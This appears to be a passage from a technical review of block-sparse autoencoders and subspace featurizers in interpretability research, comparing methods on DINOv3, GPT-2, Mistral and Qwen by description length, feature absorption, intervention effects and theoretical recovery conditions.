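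They also tested how well a single unit can detect an image class. Blocks did better than single latents at every sparsity level, and their advantage grew with block size. But some of this advantage must come from extra freedom, because they used the class labels to fit the best direction inside each block for each class, whereas a single latent has only one direction.

### Choosing the block size

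With $M$ and $k$ fixed, larger blocks always reconstruct better, because they add both atoms and active coefficients. Reconstruction alone therefore can't determine $d$. Fel and colleagues use description length instead, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation with a permitted error variance $\delta$:

$$\log_2\binom{M}{k} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{M} p_\ell\sum_{j=1}^{d}\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{\ell j}^2}{\delta}\right) + \sum_{a=1}^{n}\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{\tau_a^2}{\delta}\right) + \frac{Md(n-d)}{2N}\log_2 N .$$

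The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active blocks. The second is the number needed to encode their coordinates, where $p_\ell$ is how often block $\ell$ is active and $\sigma_{\ell j}^2$ are the variances of its coordinates when it is active. The third is the number needed to encode the remaining error, which has variances $\tau_a^2$, and the last is the number needed to encode the dictionary, divided by the number of activations $N$. Identifying blocks takes far fewer bits than identifying atoms individually. For example, if each block has three atoms, choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes 164 bits, while choosing 48 of the 24,576 atoms takes 497.

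Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on 768-dimensional DINOv3 activations, using blocks of up to 32 dimensions. At a permitted error of 20%, which hardly affects image classification, the orthonormal form gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. For the free form, the best size was one to three, so in some settings single directions did at least as well. They note that the minima are shallow and trust the general trend more than any exact block size $d$.

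The comparison also holds $M$ and $k$ fixed while $d$ varies, so it sets 16 blocks of four dimensions, with 64 coefficients in total, against 16 single atoms, with only 16. Comparing the blocks with an autoencoder that has 64 active atoms would better test whether grouping itself helps, because both would have 64 coefficients.

A second way to estimate dimension is to train large blocks and measure how much of each block the data fill. For blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the average stable rank, a measure of dimension that gives little weight to weak directions, levelled off near three. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude from an average over 32,000 blocks that most concepts in the model seem to have two to four dimensions.

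That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. The effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, was about ten for the free and orthonormal forms with 16-dimensional blocks, and under three for the group-lasso form. An average also can't show what most blocks are like. A wide block may contain several unrelated features, since the loss in the free and orthonormal forms doesn't discourage filling spare dimensions with them.

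Dalili and Mahdavi do discourage this by adding a penalty for every block, equal to $\lambda$ times the nuclear norm of $D[\ell]E[\ell]$, where $E[\ell]$ is the block's encoder. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so each direction a block reconstructs adds to the penalty, and weak directions may not be worth including.

The same penalty makes one block better than two for a single feature. On a circle of radius 1, with one active block and $\lambda = 0.1$, a single block reaches its lowest total loss, 0.19, by reconstructing every point at 90% of its length. If two blocks each take a pair of opposite quarter arcs, both need two directions, and the lowest total loss is 0.33. The same idea underlies the earlier theorem that the best solution uses one block for one evenly spread feature.

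When the inputs were sums of features, the penalty only partly adapted each block's rank to the dimension of its feature. A synthetic test used features of one to eight dimensions and blocks of width ten, and measured effective rank as the number of singular values that hold 90% of the total squared size. For blocks matched to one-dimensional features, the penalty lowered the effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still well above one. For blocks matched to eight-dimensional features, it lowered the effective rank only from 8.1 to 7.9. The penalty also reduced the explained variance from 98.3% to 97.2%.

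### Absorption and reconstruction in GPT-2

In their main language-model test, Dalili and Mahdavi compare SASA with three single-direction autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. All four had 24,576 atoms and about 120 active coefficients, and were trained on 300 million tokens. SASA grouped its atoms into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active at once. The single-direction autoencoders included BatchTopK, which shares the budget of active latents across a batch, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes.

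The comparison centres on absorption, in which a feature's usual latents stay weak or inactive and other latents represent it instead. For example, a latent for words that start with M might stay inactive for "Monday" because a Monday latent already represents the first letter.

| Percentage | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
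| Mean absorption, first letters | 21.7 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 11.3 |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 86.3 | 87.7 | 88.4 | 83.2 |

Prediction quality is 100% if GPT-2 predicts the next token as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation, and 0% if it does no better than with the activation set to zero. On this scale, SASA loses three to four times as much as the other autoencoders, although all the losses are small. The last row shows how well a language model's description of a unit predicts when the unit is active. A block that covers many related values may be harder to describe in a sentence.

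Blocks also carried more information about which member of a family was present. With at most six atoms per family, a linear classifier identified the member, such as the weekday or country, with 86.2% accuracy from SASA and 68.9% from BatchTopK, the next best method. With 24 atoms, the accuracies were closer, at 94.8% and 86.7%.

The two absorption results deserve different weight. For first letters, Dalili and Mahdavi scored single coordinates of SASA, so the result depends on the largely arbitrary axes inside each block. SASA also wasn't always best on this measure. With 60 active coefficients, its mean absorption was 10.7%, compared with 9.1% for BatchTopK. For concept families, they scored whole blocks, which avoids the problem with the axes, and SASA had the lowest mean absorption at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tested. However, a six-dimensional block can represent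 a family more flexibly than one latent can, so its size alone probably explains some of this improvement.

In GPT-2, with 12,288 atoms and 120 active coefficients, widening the blocks from two to eight dimensions lowered family absorption from 51.4% to 5.1% but also lowered prediction quality from 99.0% to 98.4%. Larger blocks improved reconstruction in DINOv3 because $k$ was fixed. In GPT-2, the number of active coefficients was fixed instead, so larger blocks meant fewer active blocks.

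### Months in Mistral 7B

In the earlier comparison with the Mistral autoencoder, 77 latents responded to month names, and the 12 that dominated the ring of months accounted for 28% of the total activity of all 77. In SASA, eight blocks responded to month names, and the two that dominated the ring accounted for 67%. One of them contained all twelve months in calendar order.

This is an improvement if the aim is to inspect fewer units, but each block has eight atoms, so two blocks have 16, more than the 12 latents. Month names still activated eight blocks, so the feature hasn't been reduced to one unit. The two autoencoders also differed in size, training data and number of active coefficients, so the grouping may not explain the whole difference.

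Dalili and Mahdavi then changed activations inside the month block, using prompts that mention a month and then repeat the sentence up to where the month should come. Removing the block's subspace from the activation at the first mention lowered the total probability of month names from 86% to 41%, while removing a random subspace had no effect. In prompts with an unrelated noun instead of a month, adding the block's average month vector raised the probability from 6% to 35%, and adding twice that vector raised it to 79%.

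The block affects whether the model predicts a month. But the score sums the probabilities of all twelve months, so it doesn't show that the block determines which month the model predicts. The added vector was also a single direction, so a one-dimensional feature could produce the same effect.

Some blocks seem too broad to be single features. One six-dimensional block in GPT-2 responded to weekdays, months, years and seasons, which occupied separate regions inside it. If each token expresses only one of these, the block contains what Engels and colleagues call a mixture, and under their definition it would split into smaller features.

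### How many samples a subspace needs

Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that learning a subspace can take less data than learning a tiling. This could matter in practice because generating Mistral's activations took about 25 times as long as SASA's forward and backward passes on them.

Their first bound concerns a fixed tiling with $N$ atoms, one active at a time. For every atom to receive at least one sample with probability $1-\eta$, the number of samples must be at least

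$$(N-1)\log\frac{N(1-\eta)}{\eta} .$$

Under their second bound, estimating a $d$-dimensional subspace to within a relative error $\varepsilon$ takes at most $128\,d^2\log(2n/\eta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, if the samples are noise-free and spread evenly over a sphere in the subspace.

For a plane in 768 dimensions, with 10% error and 99% confidence, the second bound requires about 611,000 samples, while the first requires only 111 for a tiling with 16 atoms. But the second bound is extremely loose. Without noise, any $d$ independent samples span the subspace exactly, so two are enough for a plane. Comparing two samples with at least 111 favours blocks, and the advantage grows in higher dimensions. Neither count estimates what training on real activations would require, because they contain noise and several features at once.

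### Dividing the whole space into perpendicular blocks

Huang and Hahn drop the assumption that only a few blocks are active. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, learns a rotation of the activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks whose dimensions add up to $n$. The blocks are exactly perpendicular, so once they are known, every activation splits uniquely into one contribution from each block. This rules out superposition between blocks, but many features can still share a block if they rarely occur together.

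The method finds the rotation by minimizing the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour, which it looks up separately within each block. Suppose every activation is the sum of a weekday and a month, in perpendicular planes and without noise. With the right planes, two activations coincide in the weekday block whenever they share a weekday. Among three other random activations, at least one shares a given activation's weekday 37% of the time, and at least one shares its month 23% of the time. If a rotation mixes the two planes, activations usually coincide in a block only when both the weekday and the month match, and at least one of the three matches both only 4% of the time. The right planes therefore tend to give closer neighbours.

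The method determines block sizes by repeated merging. It starts training with small blocks of equal size. At intervals, it estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks, divides this by the pair's total dimension, and merges pairs above a threshold. Merging stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

Huang and Hahn also explain the objective as making the blocks as independent as possible. This connects it only loosely to independent subspace analysis, because they omit a factor equal to the block's dimension from the entropy formula they cite, and they minimise distances instead of their logarithms. They also allow only rotations, so the blocks must be perpendicular. If independent weekday and month planes are at 45 degrees to each other, their decomposition is unique under the theorem of Gutch and Theis, but perpendicular blocks cannot match it. Rescaling the data first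 to equal variance in all directions would make such planes perpendicular.

On a small synthetic model with 40 features in two groups, the method recovered both groups almost perfectly. With 400 features in four groups, it returned five blocks because training sometimes stopped at an imperfect solution.

Huang and Hahn ran tests on GPT-2 using mechanisms that earlier researchers had worked out. They replaced one block of an activation at a time with its value from another prompt and measured how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few blocks. Their score is near 0 if all blocks matter equally and near 1 if only one does. Their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of sparse-autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. They chose the training settings by their results on these same tests, so 0.71 is probably somewhat too high.

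They also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B with prompts such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", where the context contradicts what the model has learned. One 256-dimensional block affected whether the model used its stored knowledge, and a 64-dimensional block affected whether it used the context. They found a similar separation in Gemma-2-2B.

These blocks are far larger than the weekday plane. In the language models, merging started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, and typical blocks in GPT-2 encoded the current token, the previous token, the position or the topic. A weekday would be one of many values inside the current-token block, so the method may identify the variables a model uses, but it wouldn't isolate the weekday plane.

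### Angles between learned blocks, and agreement across runs

SASA's theory assumes $(2k-1)\mu_S < 1$, the standard coherence condition. Fel and colleagues expect features that occur together to have nearly perpendicular subspaces, because overlap causes interference, but they give no measurement.

Dalili and Mahdavi measured the overlap between blocks in a GPT-2 autoencoder with 2,048 six-dimensional blocks, ten of them active at once. For each of the 500 most active blocks, they kept the directions that hold 90% of its variance, then computed the largest cosine between each pair of blocks. The median was 0.131, about what random five-dimensional subspaces would give. Only 0.16% of pairs, or about 200, were above 0.5.

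With ten active blocks, the coherence condition requires every cosine to be below 0.053, so even a typical pair of blocks fails it. By the earlier lower bound, any dictionary of 2,048 six-dimensional blocks in 768 dimensions has $\mu_S \geq 0.086$, so no training method could extend the guarantee beyond six active blocks at this dictionary size. The learned blocks may well be recoverable in practice, as in the synthetic tests, but the theorem cited for SASA doesn't cover them.

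The dimension bound $n \geq 2kd$ is easier to meet. SASA's main GPT-2 model needs 240 of its 768 dimensions. The largest DINOv3 models have 384 active coefficients and need all 768 dimensions.

No one has tested whether these designs learn the same blocks in different runs. Dalili and Mahdavi trained with several random seeds but used them only to put error bars on their scores, and Fel and colleagues didn't match blocks across seeds either. Similar absorption scores don't imply similar subspaces, so the test would have to compare the blocks' principal angles. Even if the blocks matched well, that wouldn't establish what they mean. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes the same point about ordinary features.

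The estimate of two to four dimensions per concept also comes only from a vision model. SASA shows that block autoencoders can be trained on language models, but its experiments compare a few fixed widths and don't measure description length. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity applied directly to language would be the wrong assumption, and suggest that hierarchical or temporal structure may need other kinds of units.
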